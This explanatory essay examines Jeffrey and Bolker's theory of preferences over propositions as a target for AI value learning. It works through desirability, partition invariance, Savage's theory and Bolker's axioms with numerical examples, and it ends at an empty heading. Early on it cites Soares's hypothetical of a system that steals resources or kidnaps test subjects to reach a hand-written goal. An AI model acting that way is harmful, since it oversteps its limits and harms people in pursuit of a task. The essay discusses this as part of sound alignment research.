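# Preferences over propositions as a target for AI value learning

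## Value learning and the question of what preferences are about

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from data, instead of being given a goal written by hand. The data may be people's choices, their ratings of a system's answers, or their replies to direct questions. Most work assumes that the thing to infer is a utility function, which gives each complete state or history of the world a number for how good it is. A theory of rational preference that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s assigns the numbers to propositions instead, such as "the patient recovers" or "it rains tomorrow", which leave nearly everything else about the world open.

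### Why the target is usually a utility function

The case for value learning starts from the fact that hand-written goals can fail badly. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a very capable system told to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a person's body without harming the person. This goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects, and if a programmer forbids one bad method, the system will search for another. Soares compares the difficulty to recognising cats in a video. Nobody can write a formal test for what a cat looks like, but a program can learn to recognise cats from labelled pictures. A value learner would also learn from data, but it would rate outcomes instead of classifying images. Soares then asks "What are outcomes?" and what format a data set for value learning would have.

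Most researchers have aimed to learn some kind of utility function. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability, according to the LessWrong forum's page *Value learning*. Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the boldest form of the project as learning one explicit utility function from human behaviour, good enough that a machine maximising it could make the world better for people than they could themselves. Shah stipulates that the target is a utility function and mentions the usual reasons for this choice, including John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about rational preference and the fact that reinforcement learning already aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards that typically depend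 only on the current state, but Shah lets the utility function depend on the whole history.

Practical methods work in much the same way. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's values from their behaviour, on the assumption that they act effectively to get what they want. A well-known weakness, restated in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), is that many different sets of values can produce the same behaviour. In reward modeling, as set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the system first learns a reward function from a user's feedback, and reinforcement learning then trains it to score well on that function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, follows the same two steps.

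In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" in their place. They also found that the field often reduces alignment to maximising utility, which they think separates values from the lives of the people who hold them. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory would probably not satisfy them, because it still measures options by expected value and changes only what is assigned a value.

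### Worlds, propositions and expectations

Suppose Anna is going for a walk tomorrow, and how much she enjoys it depends only on whether it rains and whether she has her umbrella. This gives four cases. The probabilities below are her degrees of belief, and the utilities measure how good each case would be for her.

| Case | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, umbrella | 0.3 | 6 (comfortable) |
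| Rain, no umbrella | 0.1 | 0 (wet and miserable) |
| Dry, umbrella | 0.3 | 6 (comfortable) |
| Dry, no umbrella | 0.3 | 10 (very comfortable) |

Each row is a simplified world. A world in the full sense is a way things could be that settles every proposition, including what Anna's neighbour has for breakfast. The four rows settle only propositions about rain and umbrellas. Each additional independent yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds, so thirty such questions give more than a billion.

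A proposition, which decision theorists also call an event, is something that can be true or false. "It rains" is true in the first two rows and false in the others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true. On that reading, "it rains" is the set of the first two rows. Four rows yield sixteen such sets, from the empty set, which is the impossible proposition, to the set of all four, which is the proposition that is true whatever happens.

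These sixteen propositions form an algebra, which is a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not". If "it rains" and "Anna has her umbrella" belong to it, so do "it rains and Anna has her umbrella" and "it does not rain". This definition doesn't involve worlds, so one can start with propositions and the rules for combining them, and leave open whether any proposition is so detailed that no more detail can be added.

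Probabilities of propositions come from adding up rows. Rain has probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If it does rain, the chance that Anna has her umbrella is 0.3 / 0.4, or three quarters, which is a conditional probability. A conditional expectation goes one step further and averages the utilities with conditional probabilities as the weights:

expected utility given rain = ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 0 = 4.5

The same calculation gives 8 for a dry day, so Anna would rather learn that it will be dry, by a margin of 3.5. The 4.5 for rain depends both on how much she dislikes rain and on how likely she thinks she is to have the umbrella when it rains. If she were certain she would forget it on wet days, rain would be worth 0 to her, even though her tastes hadn't changed.

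### Two standard theories of utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive utilities like those in the table from preferences. Their agent ranks lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose Anna can choose between a comfortable walk for certain and a lottery that gives her the very comfortable walk with probability p and the miserable one otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.6, the comfortable walk lies six tenths of the way up the scale from the worst outcome to the best, so its utility is 6 if the miserable walk's is 0 and the very comfortable walk's is 10. The theorem has four axioms. Completeness requires that she can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out circular rankings. Continuity requires that if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that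 a component two lotteries share with the same probability makes no difference to which she prefers. An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over the lottery's outcomes o. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that we can multiply it by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Anna's 0, 6 and 10 could equally be 32, 42.8 and 50.

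The options in those lotteries come with stated probabilities, but tomorrow's weather does not. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives the probabilities from preferences as well. Savage separates states of the world, which the agent cannot control and is unsure about, from consequences, which are what the agent cares about. An act is a function from states to consequences: leaving the umbrella at home takes "dry" to the very comfortable walk and "rain" to the miserable one. The agent's ranking of acts reveals its beliefs, because someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on a dry day presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that if the ranking satisfies six axioms, there is exactly one probability function P over states, and a utility function u unique up to a positive affine transformation, such that the agent ranks each act f by the sum of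 P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s.

To get this result, Savage requires the agent to rank every act, meaning every function from states to consequences, whether or not anyone could perform it. With two states and three consequences there are nine acts, one of which gives Anna a miserable wet walk whether it rains or not. Describing consequences more carefully makes the problem worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with an example about lemonade. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so a proper description of the consequence has to include the weather: "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". But then the theory also needs an act that yields this consequence in the state where the weather is cold.

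### Whole worlds or propositions

Both theories assign utility first to final outcomes and derive the value of everything else from them. Three outcomes are enough for a decision about a walk, but a system meant to learn what people care about in general has no such short list, because almost anything might matter to someone. If its outcomes must include everything that matters, they become complete states or histories of the world. The question is therefore whether a learned value system must score whole worlds or can value propositions directly.

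Nobody asks people which of two complete worlds is better, because describing them would never end. People who rate chatbot answers compare two passages of text, and voters and patients answer questions a sentence or two long.

Researchers treat language models the same way. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, among them "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had 23 models choose between two at a time. The prompt presents the two options as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" To turn the choices into numbers, they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities with its own mean and spread. The further one outcome's mean is above another's, relative to their combined spread, the more often the model should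 choose it, according to the fitted formula.

Despite the word "implied" in that prompt, no single state of the world follows from the arrival of a parrot. The sentence could be true whether the world is at war or at peace, and whether the new owner loves birds or is allergic to them. To answer sensibly, a model must estimate what else would probably be true, just as Anna needed a view about her umbrella before she could say how bad rain would be. What Mazeika and colleagues call the utility of an outcome therefore appears to be the value of a proposition.

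Such numbers can predict choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports such fits for 28 combinations of model and subject area, and each predicted more than 85% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting. This is evidence that the short descriptions fall into a fairly stable order, but it doesn't show what explains that order. A defender of utility over worlds can reply that each description stands for a lottery over the worlds in which it is true, and that the fitted number is an expected utility, like Anna's 4.5. On this view, the utility function over worlds still exists, though nobody has written it down.

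A value learner that scores worlds must use people's answers about parrots and property rights to infer numbers for complete worlds, which no one has ever rated. It also needs a format for describing a complete world, and the people whose values it is learning do not think in any such format. A system that assigns values to propositions can store what it learns at the level of detail people provided. The drawback, as in Anna's case, is that a number attached to "it rains" mixes what she wants with what she believes.

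Jeffrey set out the propositional theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In this theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions in one algebra, and the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that proposition. Bolker proved in 1966 that any preferences over propositions that satisfy certain axioms can be represented this way. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) presented the result as a foundation for Jeffrey's model and related that model to the classical ones.

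Decision theorists still use the theory. London and Mohseni (2025) chose it for *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, which studies how agents come to understand their own values better. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. Each can put a value on "we divide the orange" before noticing that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. They can later split this coarse proposition into finer ones.

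Abram Demski's 2020 essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* brought the theory into AI alignment. Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility, on which a rational agent's preferences come from a computable function that scores complete physical configurations of the universe. He argues that one can reject this view and remain an orthodox Bayesian, someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and ranks options by expected value, because Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms don't require there to be any worlds. He also finds it hard to believe, even as an approximation, that humans have a utility function, and much easier to believe that "humans have expectations on propositions".

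## The desirability of a proposition, and why it does not depend on how the possibilities are divided

The expectations that Demski attributes to humans are what Jeffrey called desirabilities. The desirability of a proposition A, written V(A), is how good an agent expects things to be if A is true. If A and B exclude each other and both have a probability above zero, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

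The lecture notes *Utility* lead up to this rule with a picnic that will be held in one of three parks. Suppose Anna likes Alder Park best, Buckeye Park second and Cedar Park least. Learning that the picnic will be in Alder or Buckeye can't please her more than learning that it will be in Alder, or less than learning that it will be in Buckeye, so desirabilities don't add up as probabilities do. The value of "Alder or Buckeye" depends on how likely she thinks each park is, so it isn't simply the midpoint. If she thinks Buckeye very unlikely, "Alder or Buckeye" is nearly as good as Alder. For example, if Alder is worth 10 to her and Buckeye 4, and she gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.02, leaving 0.88 for Cedar, then "Alder or Buckeye" is worth (0.1 × 10 + 0.02 × 4) / 0.12 = 9.

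Dividing by 0.12 turns the weights into conditional probabilities. If the picnic is in one of those two parks, the chance that it is in Alder is five sixths, and five sixths of 10 plus one sixth of 4 is again 9. Without the division, the answer would be 1.08, and every unlikely proposition would have a desirability close to zero however good it was.

The rule is simpler in terms of weighted desirability, Q(A) = P(A) × V(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) + P(B), which is the probability of "A or B", gives

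Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B)

If a proposition is divided into mutually exclusive possibilities, its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities. Its probability times its desirability is therefore the sum of the same product for each possibility. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, calls this product "a convenient construction". It needn't match any attitude people recognise in themselves, but it makes the proofs short.

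### A refreshing swim

Savage's theory values consequences in their own right, and one of his examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome objects that a swimmer might get cramp and drown. How much someone wants the swim therefore depends on how likely they think cramp and drowning are.

Suppose a swim without cramp is worth 10, a swim with a cramp that the swimmer survives is worth −10, and a swim that ends in drowning from cramp is worth −1,010. If one cramp in a hundred is fatal, a swim with cramp is worth 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × (−1,010) = −20. If the chance of cramp is 5%, the swim as a whole is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. A swimmer who hears that the water is cold, and now puts the chance of cramp at 30%, should lower this figure to 1, even though their tastes haven't changed.

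Broome thinks the same holds for anything one might want, since one can never be certain what good or harm it will bring. He allows one possible exception, complete worlds, which leave nothing uncertain. The utility of a world does not depend on beliefs. If there are finitely many worlds, the desirability of A is the expected utility given A, as with Anna's 4.5 for a rainy walk.

If an agent doesn't care how a proposition comes true, its value to them doesn't depend on their beliefs, even if the proposition is much coarser than a world. *Utility* calls such a proposition a concern. For someone who wants only to be free of pain, "I am free of pain" is a concern, because being pain-free and rich is no better for them than being pain-free and poor. If they also want to be rich, the value of being pain-free depends on how likely they think they are to be rich as well. Their concerns are then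 the four combinations of being in pain or pain-free and being rich or poor. If people had this few ultimate wants, a value learner could learn the values of a few concerns instead of the values of complete worlds.

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) sees no reason to think that people generally have preferences that no information could change. People want wealth, good looks and health in most circumstances, but not if having them would make others envious enough to kill them. Bradley thinks even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs. These examples show that the short phrases people use for their wants are not concerns. Some longer descriptions might be, but nobody has a list of such descriptions for a real person.

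### Desirability as the value of news

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, explains that an agent ranks X above Y in desirability if, all things considered, she would rather learn that X is true than that Y is true. For this reason, Allan Gibbard and William Harper called desirability "news value."

How good a piece of news is depends on what the agent already expected. Her starting point is the desirability of the certain proposition T, which is how good she expects things to be before she learns anything. Since either A or its negation must be true, the formula gives

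P(A)V(A) + P(not A)V(not A) = V(T)

So A is good news, with a desirability above V(T), exactly when its negation is bad news. The equation also shows that desirability does not measure importance. Suppose that V(T) is 0, that the chance of Anna's house burning down tonight is one in 10,000, and that the fire would have a desirability of −9,999 for her. Then "the house does not burn down tonight" has a desirability of only 1, while a small bonus at work could easily have a desirability of 3. A system that used desirability to judge how much Anna cares about something would rank the bonus above the house. The difference in desirability between a proposition and its negation is a better guide to importance, and for the fire it is 10,000.

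If Anna were certain that there would be no fire, the desirability of "no fire" would be V(T), and the desirability of "fire" would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (2009) treats this as a defect. A person who has firmly decided on one option should still be able to say which rejected option was better, but Jeffrey's formula doesn't allow that comparison.

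Welcome news can also differ from what a person would bring about if they could. In an example from *Utility*, Hans is convinced that a ghost lives in his attic and fears that it will keep him awake. "There is a quiet ghost in my attic tonight" is good news for Hans, because the only alternative he takes seriously is a noisy ghost. If he had full control over the attic, he would have no ghost there. A machine that provided quiet ghosts because it had learned only that Hans welcomes news of them would be acting against his wishes.

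### Holding other things equal

When people say that they would prefer one thing to another, they often mean that they would prefer it if everything else stayed the same. Suppose Anna is going to a party. She likes beer and finds Bob tiresome, but Bob usually brings the beer. The four cases are worth this much to her:

| | Beer | No beer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob comes | 6 | 0 |
| Bob stays away | 8 | 2 |

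Other things equal, Anna would rather Bob stayed away, because his absence is worth 2 more to her than his presence whether or not there is beer. But if the chance of beer is 0.9 when Bob comes and 0.2 when he doesn't, "Bob comes" has a desirability of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, and "Bob stays away" has a desirability of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, so she would rather hear that he is coming. These two preferences are consistent, and either could be her honest answer if someone asks whether she wants Bob to come.

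The "other things equal" answer depends on which other things we hold equal. This matters for a value learner, which might otherwise seem better off with that answer because it appears to leave out Anna's beliefs about beer. Suppose we hold fixed whether the party has exactly one of Bob and beer. If it has both or neither, Anna prefers that Bob come, since both is worth 6 and neither is worth 2. If it has only one, she prefers that he stay away, since beer without Bob is worth 8 and Bob without beer is worth 0. When we held the beer fixed, she preferred that he stay away in either case, yet the four cases and their values are the same. Holding the beer fixed is more natural, but a machine would have to learn which descriptions people find natural. Desirability doesn't require that judgement, because it is the same however we divide the cases.

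### Partition invariance

A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a rainy day, which one can divide coarsely, by whether one goes to the beach, or finely, by how many millimetres of rain fall in an hour. To calculate the desirability of X with a partition E₁, …, Eₙ, take the desirability of each combination "X and Eᵢ", weight it by the probability of Eᵢ given X, and add up the results:

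V(X) = P(E₁|X) V(X and E₁) + … + P(Eₙ|X) V(X and Eₙ)

Any Eᵢ that has no chance of being true together with X is left out of the calculation. Joyce calls the formula partition invariant because it gives the same answer for every partition. The proof takes three steps.

1. By definition, P(Eᵢ|X) = P(X and Eᵢ) / P(X). Each term of the sum is therefore Q(X and Eᵢ) / P(X).
2. The propositions "X and E₁", …, "X and Eₙ" exclude one another, and X is true exactly when one of them is. Since weighted desirability adds up over propositions that exclude each other, the terms Q(X and Eᵢ) add up to Q(X).
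3. The whole sum is therefore Q(X) / P(X), which is V(X). The partition has dropped out.

The proof doesn't refer to worlds or require the Eᵢ to be fully detailed. In the swim example, dividing the possibilities into cramp and no cramp gave a desirability of 8.5. Dividing them into three cases, with probabilities of 0.95 for no cramp, 0.0495 for a survived cramp and 0.0005 for drowning, gives 9.5 − 0.495 − 0.505, which is also 8.5.

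### To study or to loaf

Not every way of averaging has this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. He reasons that if he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. Suppose the four cases are worth this much to him:

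| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Loaf | 10 | 0 |

A student's chance of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.1 if he loafs, and he is equally likely to do either, so his overall chance of passing is 0.5. If he uses this overall chance as the weight for both options, studying is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3 and loafing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Loafing would come out 2 higher whatever the overall chance of passing was, because it is worth 2 more whether he passes or fails.

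Now suppose the student divides the same four cases by whether the result matches the effort. It matches if he studies and passes or if he loafs and fails, which has probability 0.9. With 0.9 and 0.1 as the weights, studying is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and loafing is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. His beliefs, values and method of averaging are the same as before, but the recommendation has reversed.

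Jeffrey's formula uses the probabilities conditional on each option. With the pass/fail division, it gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7 for studying and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 for loafing. With the other division, it gives 7 and 1 again, as the proof implies.

| Weights | Division | Study | Loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probabilities | Pass / fail | 3 | 5 |
| Overall probabilities | Result matches effort / does not | 7 | 1 |
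| Probabilities given the option | Pass / fail | 7 | 1 |
| Probabilities given the option | Result matches effort / does not | 7 | 1 |

The overall probabilities gave the right answer with the match division because the chance of a match happens to be 0.9 whether the student studies or loafs. They gave the wrong answer with the pass/fail division because what he does changes his chance of passing. Jeffrey's formula also gives the same desirabilities however likely he is to study, as long as he hasn't ruled either option out. A student who was 99% sure that he would loaf would still get desirabilities of 7 and 1. Studying causes the better result in this example, but when an act is only a sign of a good result, decision theorists disagree about whether to choose by desirability.

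### Savage's small worlds

Savage's formula weights each state by its overall probability, so with "pass" and "fail" as the states, it would recommend loafing. Savage avoids this by requiring states that are independent of the acts. The student therefore has to find states other than "pass" and "fail", which can be hard. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a smoker is deciding whether to quit. The obvious states are the lengths of life the smoker might have, but these aren't independent of the choice, because smoking shortens life. Savage's theory would need other states, such as the ways the smoker's body might be disposed to react to tobacco.

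A suitable set of states may always exist, but someone has to choose it, and that requires knowing which states the agent considers independent of her acts. As the encyclopedia points out, this is already information about her beliefs, which Savage hoped to derive from her preferences.

Bradley uses a decision about health insurance to show how quickly the work of describing states and consequences grows. The natural states are good health and poor health, and the natural consequences are amounts of money. But money may be worth more to a sick person, because they have to pay for help, or less, because they enjoy it less. Savage's theory requires a consequence to be equally good in every state, so the description of each consequence must also cover help from friends and family, public services and the person's state of mind. People with insurance may also take less care of their health, so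 the states aren't independent of the purchase. To make them independent, the states must describe the genetic, environmental and historical factors behind the connection. Bradley adds that Savage's requirements are in tension, because it is easiest to say what an act will lead to in each state if the consequences are coarse, but only detailed consequences are equally good in every state.

Savage was aware of the problem. He distinguished the grand world, described fully enough to settle everything the agent cares about, from the small worlds in which people frame their decisions. He summed up his own approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing one with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by his son, quotes the passage. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage thought it "preposterous"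 and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory where people can't look before they leap.

Binmore concludes that Savage's theory is valid only in small worlds, while Joyce writes that Savage's formula is sure to be correct only for grand-world decisions. These claims only appear to conflict, because Binmore and Joyce mean different things by a small world. Binmore means a setting simple enough for the agent to examine every possibility in advance, as in a game. For Joyce, a small-world decision is one whose description leaves open things that the agent cares about. On both accounts, Savage's formula needs a complete list of what matters, which agents rarely have when making everyday decisions.

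Joyce therefore thinks that any acceptable theory of rational choice must be partition invariant. With Jeffrey's formula, the buyer of health insurance can keep the two natural states, good health and illness. If insured people take less care, the probability of good health given the purchase is a little lower. The desirability of being insured and ill is a little higher if money is worth more in sickness. The buyer still has to estimate these numbers, which may be hard, but people have some idea of how insurance and illness work, and the buyer doesn't have to redesign the problem first.

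### What a value learner gains

Partition invariance means that a value learner can start at any level of detail. It can store a value for "a swim with friends" because that is what people told it about, and later divide the swim by whether someone gets a cramp, by water temperature or by who comes along. As long as the probability-weighted average of the new values equals the old value, everything the system worked out from the old value still holds.

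The system can also choose whichever division it has the best information for. If there are good statistics on cramp in cold water and none on cramp after lunch, it can divide the possibilities by water temperature. Bradley notes that a description with too few features may leave out something important, and one with too many takes more effort than the decision is worth. Because the formula gives the same desirability however the possibilities are divided, the choice of division becomes a question of convenience. And if the system asks someone to value both the swim as a whole and the possibilities it is divided into, it can check whether the answers are consistent.

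People's judgements may well not be partition invariant, even though the formula is. Someone might value the swim at 8.5, then think about cramp and drowning separately and give answers that average to 2. Psychologists have long known that unpacking a description like this can shift people's judgements of probability. The two values are inconsistent, but the formula doesn't identify what should change. Perhaps the person forgot about drowning when they gave the first answer, or perhaps the mention of drowning made a remote danger seem likely. But if they consistently overestimate the risk of cramp, every division will give the same wrong value and the check won't detect the error.

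Savage once faced such a conflict in his own judgements. In Paris, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between several gambles, and Savage's answers violated his own axioms. According to Binmore, Savage revised his answers until they were consistent. He could decide for himself which answers to give up, but a system that has learned from thousands of people must either ask them or decide on their behalf.

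## The Jeffrey-Bolker axioms and what they prove

The examples so far specified Anna's probabilities and desirabilities. A value learner often has only comparisons, each showing which of two propositions someone would rather learn is true, and must infer the probabilities and desirabilities from many of them. Bolker's theorem gives conditions under which this is possible in principle.

The theorem began as pure mathematics. Bolker was interested in quantum mechanics, where the expected value of a measurement also averages over possibilities, and he published the result in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). Jeffrey wrote in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that the theorem came before his book and made it possible.

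### The setting

The agent ranks the propositions in an algebra, except for the impossible proposition, which nobody could learn to be true. The algebra must be complete, meaning that it contains the disjunction ("A₁ or A₂ or A₃ …") of any collection of its members, even an infinite one. It must also be atomless, meaning that every proposition in the ranking divides into two mutually exclusive propositions, both possible. For example, "I swim and get cramp" divides into drowning and surviving, and each of these can be divided again without end. The algebra therefore contains no proposition that describes a single complete world, because such a proposition could not be divided.

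Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, point out a tension between requiring the algebra to be complete and requiring it to have no indivisible propositions. The easiest way to make an algebra complete is to include every set of worlds, but then it includes sets with only one world, which are indivisible. The standard example avoids this by using regions of the line from 0 to 1 as the propositions and treating two regions as the same if they differ only by points of total length zero. A single point has no length, so it counts as the impossible proposition.

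### The axioms

Write A ≽ B if A ranks at least as high as B, A ≻ B if A ranks above B, and A ~ B if they rank equally. The first axiom is that the ranking is complete and transitive:

A ≽ B or B ≽ A, for all A and B; and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C

Complete here means that the agent can compare any two propositions, which has nothing to do with the completeness of the algebra.

The averaging axiom applies to any A and B that exclude each other:

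if A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B; and if A ~ B, then A ~ (A or B) ~ B

The continuity axiom rules out sudden jumps in preference. Suppose each proposition in a sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … implies the next, and A is the disjunction of them all. If B ≻ A ≻ C, then from some point on B ≻ Aₙ ≻ C. For example, if "the train is less than ten minutes late" is better news than "there is free coffee on board", then so is "the train is less than t minutes late" for every t below ten that is close enough to ten. The same must hold when each proposition is implied by the next and A is the conjunction of them all.

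The last axiom, impartiality, is harder to read. Let A, B and C exclude one another.

If A ~ B, but C does not rank equally with them, and (A or C) ~ (B or C), then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D that excludes both A and B

For example, Anna has a raffle ticket that is sure to win one of four prizes. She doesn't care what colour her bicycle is.

| Prize | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red bicycle | 0.3 | 6 |
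| Blue bicycle | 0.1 | 6 |
| Mug | 0.3 | 0 |
| Holiday | 0.3 | 12 |

"Red bicycle or mug" is worth (0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.6 = 3, while "blue bicycle or mug" is worth 1.5. The two bicycles are equally good, but the red one is more likely, so it raises the average further above the mug's value. Replacing the mug with the holiday reverses the order. "Red bicycle or holiday" is worth 9 and "blue bicycle or holiday" is worth 10.5, because the more likely bicycle now lowers the average more.

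In general, if A and B both have desirability v and C has desirability c, then

V(A or C) = v + (c − v) × P(C) / [P(A) + P(C)]

and the same holds with B in place of A. If c differs from v, "A or C" and "B or C" are therefore equally good exactly when A and B are equally likely. If each bicycle had a probability of 0.2, both would give 2.4 with the mug and 9.6 with the holiday. Comparing the two disjunctions is thus a test of equal probability, and impartiality requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition we use.

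Savage's fourth postulate plays the role of Impartiality in his theory. We can test whether Anna thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely by offering her a choice between two gambles. One gives her a holiday if it rains and a mug if it is dry, and the other swaps the prizes. If she is indifferent, she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. The postulate requires her to give the same answer for any other two prizes that she doesn't rank equally, such as a bicycle and a pen. This test needs gambles that tie prizes to the weather, whereas Impartiality needs only propositions that Anna already has opinions about, joined by "or".

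### From a ranking to numbers

Bolker's existence theorem states that if a ranking on a complete, atomless algebra satisfies these axioms, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure Q such that, for all A and B in the ranking,

A ≽ B if and only if Q(A)/P(A) ≥ Q(B)/P(B)

A signed measure adds up over propositions that exclude each other, as a probability does, but it can be negative and need not total 1. Here the signed measure Q is desirability weighted by probability, so dividing Q by P gives the desirability V. Because P and Q both add up, V obeys the formula for "A or B". In general, more than one pair of P and Q can fit the same ranking.

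Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk that shares its title with Jeffrey's book, described the idea behind the proof with the function

J(x, A) = x × P(A) − Q(A)

which measures how far A falls short of the level x, weighted by A's probability. It is negative if A is better than x, positive if A is worse, and zero exactly when x is A's desirability. At the level of a bicycle, 6, the mug falls short by 6 × 0.3 − 0 = 1.8, and the holiday by 6 × 0.3 − 3.6 = −1.8. They cancel out, and "mug or holiday" is worth exactly 6. The proof recovers such weights from the ranking alone, in roughly four steps.

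1. Choose a level in the ranking, such as that of the red bicycle. Call propositions above it good and those below it bad. By averaging, the disjunction of two good propositions that exclude each other is good, and the disjunction of two such bad ones is bad.
2. Weigh good against bad. G and B balance if "G or B" is exactly at the chosen level, as the holiday and the mug do. Averaging keeps these weighings consistent. Suppose G balances both B and B′, and G′ balances B, where all four exclude one another. "G or B′" and "G′ or B" are then both at the level, so the disjunction of all four is too. That disjunction also divides into "G or B", which is at the level, and "G′ or B′". If "G′ or B′" were above or below the level, averaging would pull the whole away from it, so G′ and B′ must balance as well. Since every proposition is divisible and the ranking has no jumps, there is always a piece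 of the right size to put on the scales. Each level therefore gets its own signed measure, fixed except for the unit.
3. Link the levels. If A ~ B, and "A or C" and "B or C" are both at some other level, then A and B weigh the same on that level's scales. Impartiality requires them to weigh the same on the scales of every other level too. By linear algebra, the scales of any third level are then a weighted combination of the scales of the first two.
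4. All the scales are therefore combinations of just two measures. Choose a combination that gives every proposition a positive weight, and set its unit so that the certain proposition weighs 1. This is P, and a second combination serves as Q.

Steps 1 and 2 use only averaging, divisibility and continuity. Impartiality comes in at step 3, and its only effect is to give J the simple form x × P(A) − Q(A). Bolker compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate, an axiom that mathematicians later found they could replace to get other geometries.

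### Is averaging weaker than independence?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is the most disputed part of expected utility theory. Bolker's theory needs only averaging, which Broome calls "much weaker", and he counts this as an advantage of the theory. Independence also implies that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them, but it implies this whatever the proportions of the mixture. It also requires Anna to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when she compares them.

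The corresponding rule would be wrong for propositions joined by "or". Suppose the blue bicycle comes with a free helmet and is worth 7. Anna now prefers it to the red one, but "blue bicycle or mug" is worth 1.75 and "red bicycle or mug" is still worth 3, since the blue bicycle remains unlikely. Each proposition already has its own probability, so averaging is the most one can require of a single disjunction.

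Broome is right about the axiom, but it doesn't follow that the theory as a whole requires much less of people. Bea, for example, hates disappointment. She values a proposition at the number x for which the probability-weighted gains above x equal twice the probability-weighted shortfalls below x. Her raffle has five prizes: a bicycle (probability 0.4, value 6), a mug (0.1, value 0), a holiday (0.2, value 12), a pen (0.2, value 0) and a cruise (0.1, value 12). Bea values "mug or holiday" at 6, the same as the bicycle, because the weighted gain above 6 is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and twice the weighted shortfall below 6 is 2 × 0.1 × 6 = 1.2. The table shows how she values "mug or holiday" and the bicycle when we add another prize to each with "or".

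| | Alone | Or the pen | Or the cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 6 | 3 | 6.67 |
| Mug or holiday | 6 | 3 | 7.2 |

Bea always obeys averaging, but she violates impartiality because she is indifferent in the comparison with the pen and not in the one with the cruise. So Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to her. Bolker called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". It seems to impose much of what independence imposes in the older theory, but less visibly.

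People have long disputed whether choices like Bea's are irrational. Theories that allow for avoiding disappointment or regret grew out of Allais's gambles, in which Savage's own choices violated his axioms. Mongin and Baccelli think these theories show what is special about expected utility better than Jeffrey's theory does. A value learner built on Bolker's axioms would correct Bea's answers as errors, when they might be a stable feature of what she wants.

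### Does impartiality presuppose the theory?

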